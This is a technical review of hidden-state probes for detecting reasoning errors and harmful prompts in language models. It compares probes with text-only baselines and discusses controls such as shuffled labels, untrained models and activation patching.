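A detector can follow a trained probe's score from token to token instead of measuring how far the hidden state moves. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) did this for seven reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. A small neural network transforms each token's hidden state at several layers, and the probe combines the layers' separate outputs into one score. The probe doesn't calculate changes between layers.

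To give a score after every token, the probe must summarise the tokens so far. Max-pooling does this by keeping the highest value in each dimension of the transformed vectors. If the vectors for two tokens are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1), the pooled vector is (0.5, 0.9). Average pooling would give (0.35, 0.5), and using only the last token would give (0.5, 0.1).

The choice of pooling method matters a great deal, but the reported size of the effect has changed. An earlier abstract of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reported that average pooling and last-token reading fell to near chance, while max-pooling reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. In the revised paper, average pooling is no longer near chance. On predicting harmful responses, max-pooling averaged 0.925, average pooling 0.913 and last-token reading 0.720. The last-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next,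 so the result depended heavily on which token was read.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then summarised each sequence of scores by features such as its mean, trend and how often it crossed that mean, and trained a second classifier on these features. For mathematics, they trained the probe on ProcessBench and tested whether it predicted wrong final answers on GSM8K and MATH. The probe's single max-pooled score had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, depending on the model.

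The features raised AUROC by 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.06 on MATH when the second classifier was trained on other chains from the same benchmark. Part of the GSM8K gain may be trivial, because a classifier with labelled GSM8K examples can learn to reverse a probe with an AUROC of 0.31, which gives 0.69. In a stricter test, the classifier was trained on six kinds of MATH problem and tested on a seventh. It beat the single score in 38 of 49 cases, by 0.063 on average. When the classifier was trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, five of the seven models showed no gain.

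Chrabąszcz and colleagues stress that the features help most where the single score is weakest. In mathematics, the correlation between the single score's AUROC and the gain from the features is about −0.9. Part of this correlation is expected because the gain is the new AUROC minus the old one, and a low starting AUROC leaves more room to improve.

Predictions of harmful responses improved gradually as the chain of reasoning went on, whereas predictions of mathematical errors were close to their best after about 5% of the chain. The researchers take this to mean that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost at once. However, a model has seldom made its decisive mistake by that point, so the early score could instead reflect how hard the problem is.

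### Four tokens into the chain

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found an even earlier signal. Qwen3-8B attempted 1,500 problems from MATH, half from the two easiest of its five difficulty levels and half from the two hardest. A logistic regression on the final-layer hidden states, averaged over the first four reasoning tokens, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. This method does not measure any change in the hidden states.

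Four tokens are too few for any real reasoning, so the probe must mostly detect something about the question. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, since the model solved 85.1% of the easy half of the problems and 32.1% of the hard half. Knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe detects somewhat more than that, since its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. But each half still mixes two difficulty levels and many topics, so these scores could also reflect the question. A probe of the question's last token, before any reasoning, would show whether the first four tokens add any information.

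David's baseline was much weaker. It combined the uncertainty of the next token with the length of the chain so far, which is the same for nearly every chain at a given point. Its AUROC after eight tokens was at most 0.59.

The experiment also stopped the model after 512 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. This cut off 566 of the 1,500 chains, and the success rates imply about 621 failures in total. If David counted unfinished chains as wrong, about nine in ten failures were chains that were cut off. The probe may therefore predict which problems need a long solution more than which solutions contain a mistake.

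A service could use the early signal to send hard questions to a stronger model or allow more tokens for them, but not to show a user where a particular solution went wrong, because the signal appears before the model makes the mistake.

### Three ways to get a wrong answer

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough test of whether probes can find the mistake. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote 144,000 chains on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The researchers cut the chains into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every wrong chain, they restarted the model from about 60% of the steps, usually eight times per step and sometimes 16, and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

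A low success rate at one step doesn't prove that the chain is lost, because the model may correct itself later. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the best rate from that step onwards:

V*(t) = highest success rate at step t or any later step

The failing step is the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates at steps 0 to 5 are 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0, where step 0 is the bare problem. Then V* is 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, and the failing step is step 4. Step 2 isn't the failing step, even though its success rate is 0, because the rate rises to 0.375 at step 3.

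This definition divides wrong chains into three types. The paper calls the middle one a "PIT", but "derailed" is easier to remember:

| Type | Definition | Share of wrong chains, 8B | Missed by the probe, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | V* is 0.1 or less from the start | 53% | 79.7% |
| Derailed | The chain is recoverable until one step, then lost | 38% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | The chain is recoverable to the end | 9% | 46.6% |

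The last column refers to a "confidence probe", a small transformer that reads hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at each step so far. Subhnil and colleagues trained it in the usual way, to predict whether the final answer was correct. The probe misses a wrong chain when it assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to a correct answer.

These miss rates are high for a probe with an AUROC of 0.81 because even a well-calibrated probe will seldom give a score below 0.5 when 83% of chains are correct, as they were for the 8B model. The differences between the types of error are more informative. The probe was much better at catching near misses than derailed chains, and length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the success rate at the start didn't explain this gap in the 8B model. In the 4B model, adjusting for the same factors shrank the gap to 3.7 points. One possible reason for the gap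 is that a model close to the right answer stays visibly uncertain, while a derailed one has settled on the wrong answer.

However, that ordering depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe used the same two layers but was trained partly on the success rates from restarts. In the 8B model, the confidence probe rated a derailed chain above a near miss 76% of the time, while the second probe did so 40% of the time. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

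### The text baseline

Subhnil and colleagues checked how well the written chain alone predicts a wrong answer. Their text baseline is a classifier with eleven features, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the answer appears, and how many sentences there are. It never sees the hidden states:

| Model | Confidence probe, AUROC | Text baseline, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.814 | 0.778 |
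| Qwen3-8B | 0.809 | 0.773 |

The probe's lead of 0.036 is statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 set in advance as the minimum for crediting a probe with using the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe captures some information that these features miss. A better text classifier might match the probe, since eleven features are a crude summary of several thousand words.

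One detector passed the 0.05 test, but only on the 8B model. Given a completed wrong chain, it predicts whether the model lacked the ability to solve the problem or the chain went wrong along the way. Its input comes from transcoders, networks that rewrite a layer's feed-forward computation as a large number of features, few of them active at once. On the 8B model its AUROC was 0.721, against 0.666 for the best baseline without hidden states. On the 4B model its lead was 0.049, slightly too small to pass. The detector could help in deciding whether a second attempt is worthwhile, but only when the first is already known to have failed.

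### Looking for the failing step

Derailed chains usually fail late. The failing step comes 70% of the way through the median chain in the 4B model and 75% in the 8B model. This suggests a very simple competitor to any probe, the length rule:

failing step = f × (number of steps − 1), rounded

Subhnil and colleagues choose f using other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule would always guess step 15 in a chain of 21 steps. A guess counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the step that fails.

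The rule's main rival is the "pointer probe", which they trained on 8,971 derailed chains to pick out the failing step. It reads the completed chain in both directions, so it can use later steps to judge earlier ones. They tested it only on the 4B model. For the 8B model, they used a "value probe", which estimates the success rate at each step and applies the definition of a failing step to its estimates:

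| Test | Probe hits | Length rule hits | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B, 2,289 chains | 46.3% and 45.2% in two training set-ups | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer probe, 4B, 818 chains labelled separately | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Value probe, 8B, about 2,900 chains per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |
| Value probe with output probabilities added, 8B | 40.5% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

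No single probe beat a rule that uses only the number of steps. The pointer probe scored below the rule, by too little to show that it is worse, but after training on thousands of labelled examples it should have been clearly better.

The pointer probe appears to have learned more than length. In each run, either the probe or the rule, but not both, scored a hit on roughly a third of the chains, and these hits were split about evenly between the two. The average of five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one training set-up (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) and by 1.7 points in the other, where the interval included zero.

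A search that needs no probe did much better. It checks the success rates at every second step, then narrows down the interval in which V* first drops. The search landed within two steps of the failing step in 80.4% of the 818 chains. The comparison favors the search, however, because it used the same recorded success rates that define the right answer. The search is also slow because it needs several fresh continuations from each of about seven points per chain. The reason for trying probes was to avoid generating these continuations.

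### How far to trust the negative result

Noise in the labels limits what any probe could have scored, and nobody knows how many hits even a perfect detector would get. With only four to 16 restarts per step, chance can easily change which step is labelled as the failing one. Subhnil and colleagues labelled 815 of the derailed chains twice, with different numbers of restarts, and 84 changed type. They suspect that this noise is the main reason the pointer probe's extra information didn't raise its score.

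The restarts were also limited to 4,096 tokens, although the original chains could run to about 16,000. An early restart on a problem with a long solution could fail because it ran out of tokens. Some chains in the "capability gap" group may therefore have derailed early on a problem that the model could solve.

A bug also affected the probes' input. The code read each step's hidden state up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half of the chains the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. This shift is about one step, so it should matter less when a guess can be two steps off, but Subhnil and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the correct positions.

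The probes followed two adjacent layers from step to step, so the experiment doesn't show whether changes across the full depth of the network mark the failing step. A follow-up could train TaT's LSTM on the displacements within each step and compare its results with those of the length rule and the text baseline.

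## Controls that separate reading the model from reading the text

A detector can score well on hidden states without using anything the model has worked out, because hidden states also reflect the text's wording and length and how hard the question is, and any of these may predict the label. Each control experiment rules out only some of these explanations. The most useful controls for valid reasoning come from Villuri and colleagues, whose small model answered YES to every question while a probe told valid conclusions from invalid ones.

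### One edit per wrong conclusion

The test uses 600 of Zhou and colleagues' English proofs, which share 30 logical structures. The model receives a proof's premises and one candidate conclusion, and must output one word indicating whether the conclusion follows. Each proof appears once with its true conclusion and once with a wrong one that differs by a single edit. In 527 of the 600 proofs, the edit reverses the conclusion's meaning, as adding "not" would. Other edits only rearrange the conclusion. For example, in a proof about software, swapping "application" and "module" makes the conclusion "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" wrong.

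A language model made these edits, so its style could have revealed which conclusions were wrong. Villuri and colleagues therefore created another 503 wrong conclusions using fixed rules, such as negating the main clause, changing "some" to "all", or swapping who did what to whom.

They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. A probe that had merely memorised proof templates would fail this test. They also chose the layer afresh in each round, using only the 29 training structures, a procedure called nested selection. This made almost no difference because they ended up with layer 18 in every round.

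Nested selection can matter a lot when the signal is weak. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which correct answers to mathematics problems would survive a rewording of the problem. The organisers' baseline probe had a reported accuracy of 58.4%, but nested selection gave 55.2%. The probe's accuracy averaged 50.1% across layers.

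In Qwen3-0.6B, the logic probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on every structure. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier using a separate text-encoding model gave 0.642. The probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16, so the signal takes many layers to appear.

### The answer margin

Each of the model's output scores is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so the answer margin (the score for YES minus the score for NO) is one too:

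margin = (w(YES) − w(NO)) · h(final)

The margin between YES and NO has the same form as a linear probe, except that its weights come from the model, so it needs no labelled examples. If two valid conclusions have margins of 9 and 7 and two invalid ones have margins of 5 and 4, the model outputs YES for all four, but the margin still ranks both valid conclusions above the invalid ones.

Comparing the model's answers, the margin and a probe helps locate a failure. If the margin ranks conclusions well but the answers are no better than chance, the cutoff is in the wrong place. If the probe ranks them well and the margin doesn't, the information is in the hidden states but doesn't reach the output. If neither ranks them well, the probe provides no evidence that the model distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions.

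| Qwen3 model | Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | Margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's main problem was the cutoff. Its margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Adding four solved examples to the prompt moved that average almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy from 50% to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the margins relative to the cutoff and did little to improve their ranking.

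In the larger models the probe adds little. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 trials wrong when it answered freely, and the probe was right on about 52 of those. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it must also have gotten about 30 trials wrong that the model got right.

The margin is a fair baseline only if the prompt suits the model. When Villuri and colleagues asked for the letters A and B instead of words such as YES and NO, the 4B model's margin fell to an AUROC of 0.03 in one version, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of examples in the wrong order. Anyone who tried only that prompt would think the model's hidden states contained far more information than its output scores.

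### Taking away the premises

Whether a conclusion follows depends on the premises, so a detector of validity should fail without them. Villuri and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the candidate-only test, they deleted the premises from the model's input and trained a new probe. In the shuffled-premise test, they replaced the premises with those of another proof. The second test is useful because deleting the premises makes the prompt look odd, which could itself lower the score.

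| Input to the model | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct premises | 0.962 |
| Another proof's premises | 0.828 |
| No premises | 0.817 |

Much of the headline result therefore requires no logic. Negated conclusions are the easiest to recognise as wrong without the premises, with an AUROC of 0.933, presumably because true conclusions are rarely phrased that way. Reversals and negations together make up 856 of the 1,103 wrong conclusions across both sets.

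The result is much better for wrong conclusions that only swap roles and so use essentially the same words as the true ones. The probe scored 0.915 on these with the premises and 0.592 without them. There were only 46 such conclusions, so the figures are approximate, but a gap of 0.32 is hard to attribute to chance. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden states reflect whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

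### An ant on a grid

A second task is designed to remove the clues in the answer. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves. For example, moving 3 units left and 2 units up takes it to (−3, 2). The candidate answer gives a final position, and the model labels it right or wrong.

Each wrong answer is the right answer to another path with the same number of moves. Every endpoint therefore appears equally often as a right answer and as a wrong one, so the endpoint alone can't predict the label. The candidate-only probe scored exactly 0.500.

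Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The near-failure on the longer paths is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't always find hidden knowledge.

Even the 0.704 result may not mean the model added up the moves. An ant that never moves up can't finish above its starting point, so a probe could reject many wrong answers by comparing the directions in the question and the answer. The candidate-only test doesn't rule out such a shallow comparison.

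The results on short paths also count against the study's broader claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already visible in the output scores. The margin's lead over chance was 83% of the probe's on the logic task, but less than half of the probe's on the short paths.

### When the model writes the answer

Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusion themselves, which is closer to how people use them, and two other language models graded the results. As a baseline, the researchers used ten features of the written answer, such as length, format and whether it looked complete. For the 4B model, these features predicted correctness better than the hidden-state probe did, with an AUROC of 0.947 versus 0.818 under strict grading and 0.970 versus 0.837 under lenient grading. Combining the features with the probe didn't improve the predictions.

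Text features did well here because these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be detected without hidden states. Stronger models write wrong answers that look complete, so text features may do less well on them. In the October 2026 test on long mathematical solutions, the probe did slightly better than the text features.

The original labels caused a further problem. The researchers first marked an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference conclusion. Longer answers contain more keywords, so a probe that detects length will partly predict these labels. Testing on unfamiliar proofs does not remove this false signal, because their labels come from the same keyword rule. Under the keyword labels, the probe and the ten features scored nearly the same, at 0.856 and 0.870. With the better grading, the share of answers marked correct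 dropped from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the order of the methods changed.

Probes that predicted success before the model wrote anything did no better. Four features of the question, including the number of premises and prompt length, outperformed all of them on unfamiliar structures.

### Cases where hidden states beat the text

Text baselines don't always win. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested whether hidden states reveal what kind of step a model is taking as it solves a problem. They used eight kinds, including recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts and doing arithmetic. These are the AUROCs:

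| Model | Position in the solution | Words in the passage | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The Qwen3-8B probe still reached 0.919 on passages containing vocabulary typical of a different kind of step, so it doesn't rely only on cue words. However, a hidden state can include information from everything before the passage, while the word-based classifiers apparently received only the passage, so some of the probe's advantage may come from having more text. A fairer baseline would be a good text classifier given the whole solution up to that point. The labels also describe the type of step, not whether it is correct, so the result doesn't directly apply to error detection.

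*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) studies instructions that sound harmless but would be dangerous if a robot carried them out. The danger depends on combinations of objects and places. For example, a metal bowl is fine on a hot stove and dangerous in a microwave, while a plastic bowl is the reverse. Each word therefore appears equally often in safe and dangerous instructions, so no classifier that adds up a weight for each word can separate them. Classifiers using word frequencies or the embedding layer performed at chance, while a probe on a deep layer reached an AUROC of 0.905.

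Part of that score came from memorization, because the same combinations appeared in training and testing. A control version with the physics removed also scored above chance. When whole combinations were held out of training, the probe's score dropped to 0.718 and the control's to 0.398. The control fell below 0.5 because holding out a combination misleads a word-based classifier. If the metal bowl in the microwave is missing from training, the remaining examples show metal bowls and microwaves only in safe instructions, so the classifier will label the missing case safe. The probe had to overcome the same bias, which makes 0.718 a stronger result than it appears, although the choice of layer wasn't fully nested.

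### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A shuffled-label test trains the probe on randomly reassigned labels. The real score should be far above the scores from these runs. If it isn't, the method may be leaking test data or inflating the score by picking the best of many layers. In Vicidomini's experiment, the best of 29 layers averaged 0.588 on meaningless labels.

A probe's real score has to be compared with the whole spread of scores from shuffled labels, because their average can mislead. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace trained harmfulness probes on 20 random relabellings. The mean AUROC was 0.512, but at later stages of the model's training, individual runs scored far above or below chance. Their probe used the difference between the two groups' means. If random relabelling puts 510 harmful prompts in one group and 490 in the other, that difference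 points slightly towards harm. AUROC does not depend on the size of the difference, so a tiny imbalance can produce a very high score, or a very low one if it goes the other way.

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on a surface cue. If wrong answers tend to be longer, shuffling breaks the label's link to length and to every other feature, so the probe falls to chance whether it had used length or the logic of the answer.

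A different worry is that a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test for this in probes of grammar. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 1. A probe can succeed only by memorising these labels. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its "selectivity". A probe that does well on both tasks shows little about what the model represents.

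For TaT, one could assign a random label to each word that ends an answer, train the classifier on those labels, and test it on new questions whose answers end in the same words. A classifier with 4.76 million parameters might well predict the random labels correctly. Neither Damirchi and colleagues nor *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports such a test.

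Mohammad and Bayazıt kept the true labels but replaced HERALD's learned harm directions with random ones, then trained the rest of the detector as usual. Its average F1, which had ranged from 86.3 to 89.3 across models, fell to between 76.9 and 79.9. Flagging every prompt as harmful would score 70.8, so the detector with random directions kept roughly 40% to 50% of HERALD's advantage over that rule. The learned directions help, but harmful and harmless prompts in these benchmarks differ so much that almost any direction captures some of the difference.

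### Untrained models

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything about harm or logic, but its hidden states still depend on the input tokens. A probe that succeeds on those states must therefore be using the text.

Maruyama and Pace ran a test close to this one, probing OLMo 3 7B at 39 points in its training, starting near the beginning. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The harmfulness probe's AUROC was already about 0.9 at the earliest points and stayed high. A developer who saw only the finished model's score could easily have attributed it to the model's understanding of harm.

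They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with the same meaning but different vocabulary. At the earliest points in training, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end it was high again, so training had added the ability to recognise harm in unfamiliar words. The original test couldn't show this because recognising familiar words was enough to pass it.

A probe for true and false statements about cities scored much lower at first and improved gradually. Whether a probe scores high early therefore depends on the concept or the dataset, so each detector needs its own test.

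A low score on an untrained network wouldn't prove that TaT detects reasoning, because training also teaches a model that "purchase" and "buy" are similar, which makes wording easier to exploit. Still, running TaT on a copy of Llama with random weights would take little compute, and a high score would show that TaT can do well without anything the model learned in training.

### Matching the classifier and its input

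One detector may beat another because it has a larger classifier or more input, so researchers usually control for this by changing one thing at a time. Damirchi and colleagues trained the same LSTM on hidden states and on displacements, and this comparison was much less favourable to displacements than the one with a linear probe.

HERALD's advantage doesn't depend on the size of its final classifier. On OLMo2-7B, Mohammad and Bayazıt got an average F1 of 88.4 with an eight-parameter logistic regression and 89.4 with a 1,344-parameter network.

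The researchers' tests of the input are more worrying. Reading the first token's hidden state instead of the last token's gave an average F1 between 79.3 and 82.4 on the three models tested. The first token's hidden state can't contain information about later text. If every prompt opened with the same formatting marker, this state would be identical for all of them and useless for detection, so they presumably used the first token of the request itself. If so, a detector that uses little more than the opening word, such as "Write" or "How", scores about ten points higher than flagging everything and only six to seven points below HERALD.

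A linear classifier on the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything, gave similar results. It averaged 79.0 to 84.7 across four models, 4.2 to 7.3 points below HERALD. It is better understood as a text baseline that shows how much of the task can be solved from wording, although the paper presents it as a rival detector that reads hidden states.

### Repeated runs and new data

Training a neural network involves chance, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.0 points over three seeds for its three-reader detector, far less than the detector's lead over TaT. Damirchi and colleagues averaged three seeds but did not report the spread, which makes their smaller differences hard to judge.

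Seeds usually change only the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so if the benchmark contains a shortcut, every training run will learn it. A large number of test items can also give false confidence. The 1,200 logic trials come from only 30 structures, with 40 trials each, and trials with the same structure tend to succeed or fail together. Villuri and colleagues therefore resampled whole structures to estimate the uncertainty, which gave a range of 0.950 to 0.976 for the probe.

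Testing on new data can reveal problems that rerunning with more random seeds would not. Ishraq and colleagues trained probes to estimate how long a model would reason about a problem, then predicted that answers to easier problems would survive rewording. This prediction had an AUROC of 0.883 on 34 labelled competition results but 0.346 on an older set of mathematics problems, where the relationship reversed. The researchers traced most of the reversal to one type of rewording that the older set used mainly on easy problems, but they chose the data for that analysis after seeing the reversal.

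### Changing the hidden state

None of the controls so far shows whether the model uses what a probe detects. That takes an intervention on the hidden state.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed the same prompts many times, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Copying a hidden state from a wrong run into a correct one produced a wrong answer in up to 87.5% of 24 trials. Copying in the other direction corrected the answer in up to 33.3% of trials. Akarlar concludes that models start hallucinating easily and have difficulty recovering.

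The patches did change the output, but the asymmetry between correcting wrong runs and corrupting correct ones is doubtful. Akarlar's controls only test corrections. When the model retried these prompts without a patch, it was right only 10.4% of the time, so any disturbance might have turned a correct run into a wrong one. Akarlar did not include the obvious control of patching a correct run with a hidden state from an unrelated prompt.

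The evidence for corrections is also weak. The 33.3% success rate comes from the best of 28 layers. The average over layers was 16.0%, not far above the 12.5% from patching in a hidden state from a different prompt. The paper also reports three different success rates, 33.3%, 29.2% and 12.5%, for what seems to be the same patch at layer 20 and the first step. That much variation is unsurprising with 24 trials.

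Steering is a less precise intervention that adds a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Maruyama and Pace steered the finished OLMo model along their harmfulness directions. The model normally refused 32% of the test prompts. Pushing it towards "harmful" made it refuse nearly everything in some settings, while pushing it the other way lowered refusals only modestly. Directions from the earliest stages of training had separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9, but they didn't reliably control the finished model's refusals, partly because its internal representation had changed since then.

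Ishraq and colleagues shifted Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states along the probe's difficulty direction at layer 15 while the model worked on 60 problems. The probe's estimate at later layers moved by about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 20% more or fewer tokens if the logarithm is natural, but the length of the model's reasoning didn't change. The direction seems to correlate with difficulty without controlling how long the model reasons. However, the experiment tested only one layer and one strength, and the probe's signal is spread over 20 to 50 dimensions, so a broader intervention might still have an effect.

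### Which studies ran which controls

Neither TaT paper reports a test with shuffled labels, an untrained model or an intervention. The only text classifier in either paper is the follow-up's word-count test on HaluEval, a benchmark the follow-up then excludes. The follow-up's shortest-answer rule and wording-recovery test fill only part of that gap. Training a text classifier on the benchmarks the papers do use would be the easiest addition and probably the most informative. A dash in the table means that the study's main text describes no such control, so the table leaves out Mohammad and Bayazıt's test of refusals, which their main text doesn't cover.

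| Control | Damirchi and colleagues | *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* | Mohammad and Bayazıt | Villuri and colleagues | Ishraq and colleagues | Maruyama and Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | — | Shortest answer | Embedding layer | Word overlap, text encoder | Problem length, word frequencies | Reworded prompts |
| Model's own output | Own accuracy | Answer likelihood | — | Answer margin | Likelihood of the problem's text | — |
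| Random labels or directions | — | — | Random directions | Shuffled labels | — | Shuffled labels |
| Untrained model | — | — | — | — | — | Earliest checkpoints |
| Matched classifier or input | Same LSTM on hidden states | Larger TaT | Classifier sizes, token positions | Premises removed or shuffled | Same cutoff rule for problem length | — |
| Repeated runs or resampling | Three seeds | Three seeds for the full detector | Three seeds | Resampled structures | Refits on subsets | — |
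| Intervention | — | — | — | — | Only the probe's estimate moved | Refusals rose |
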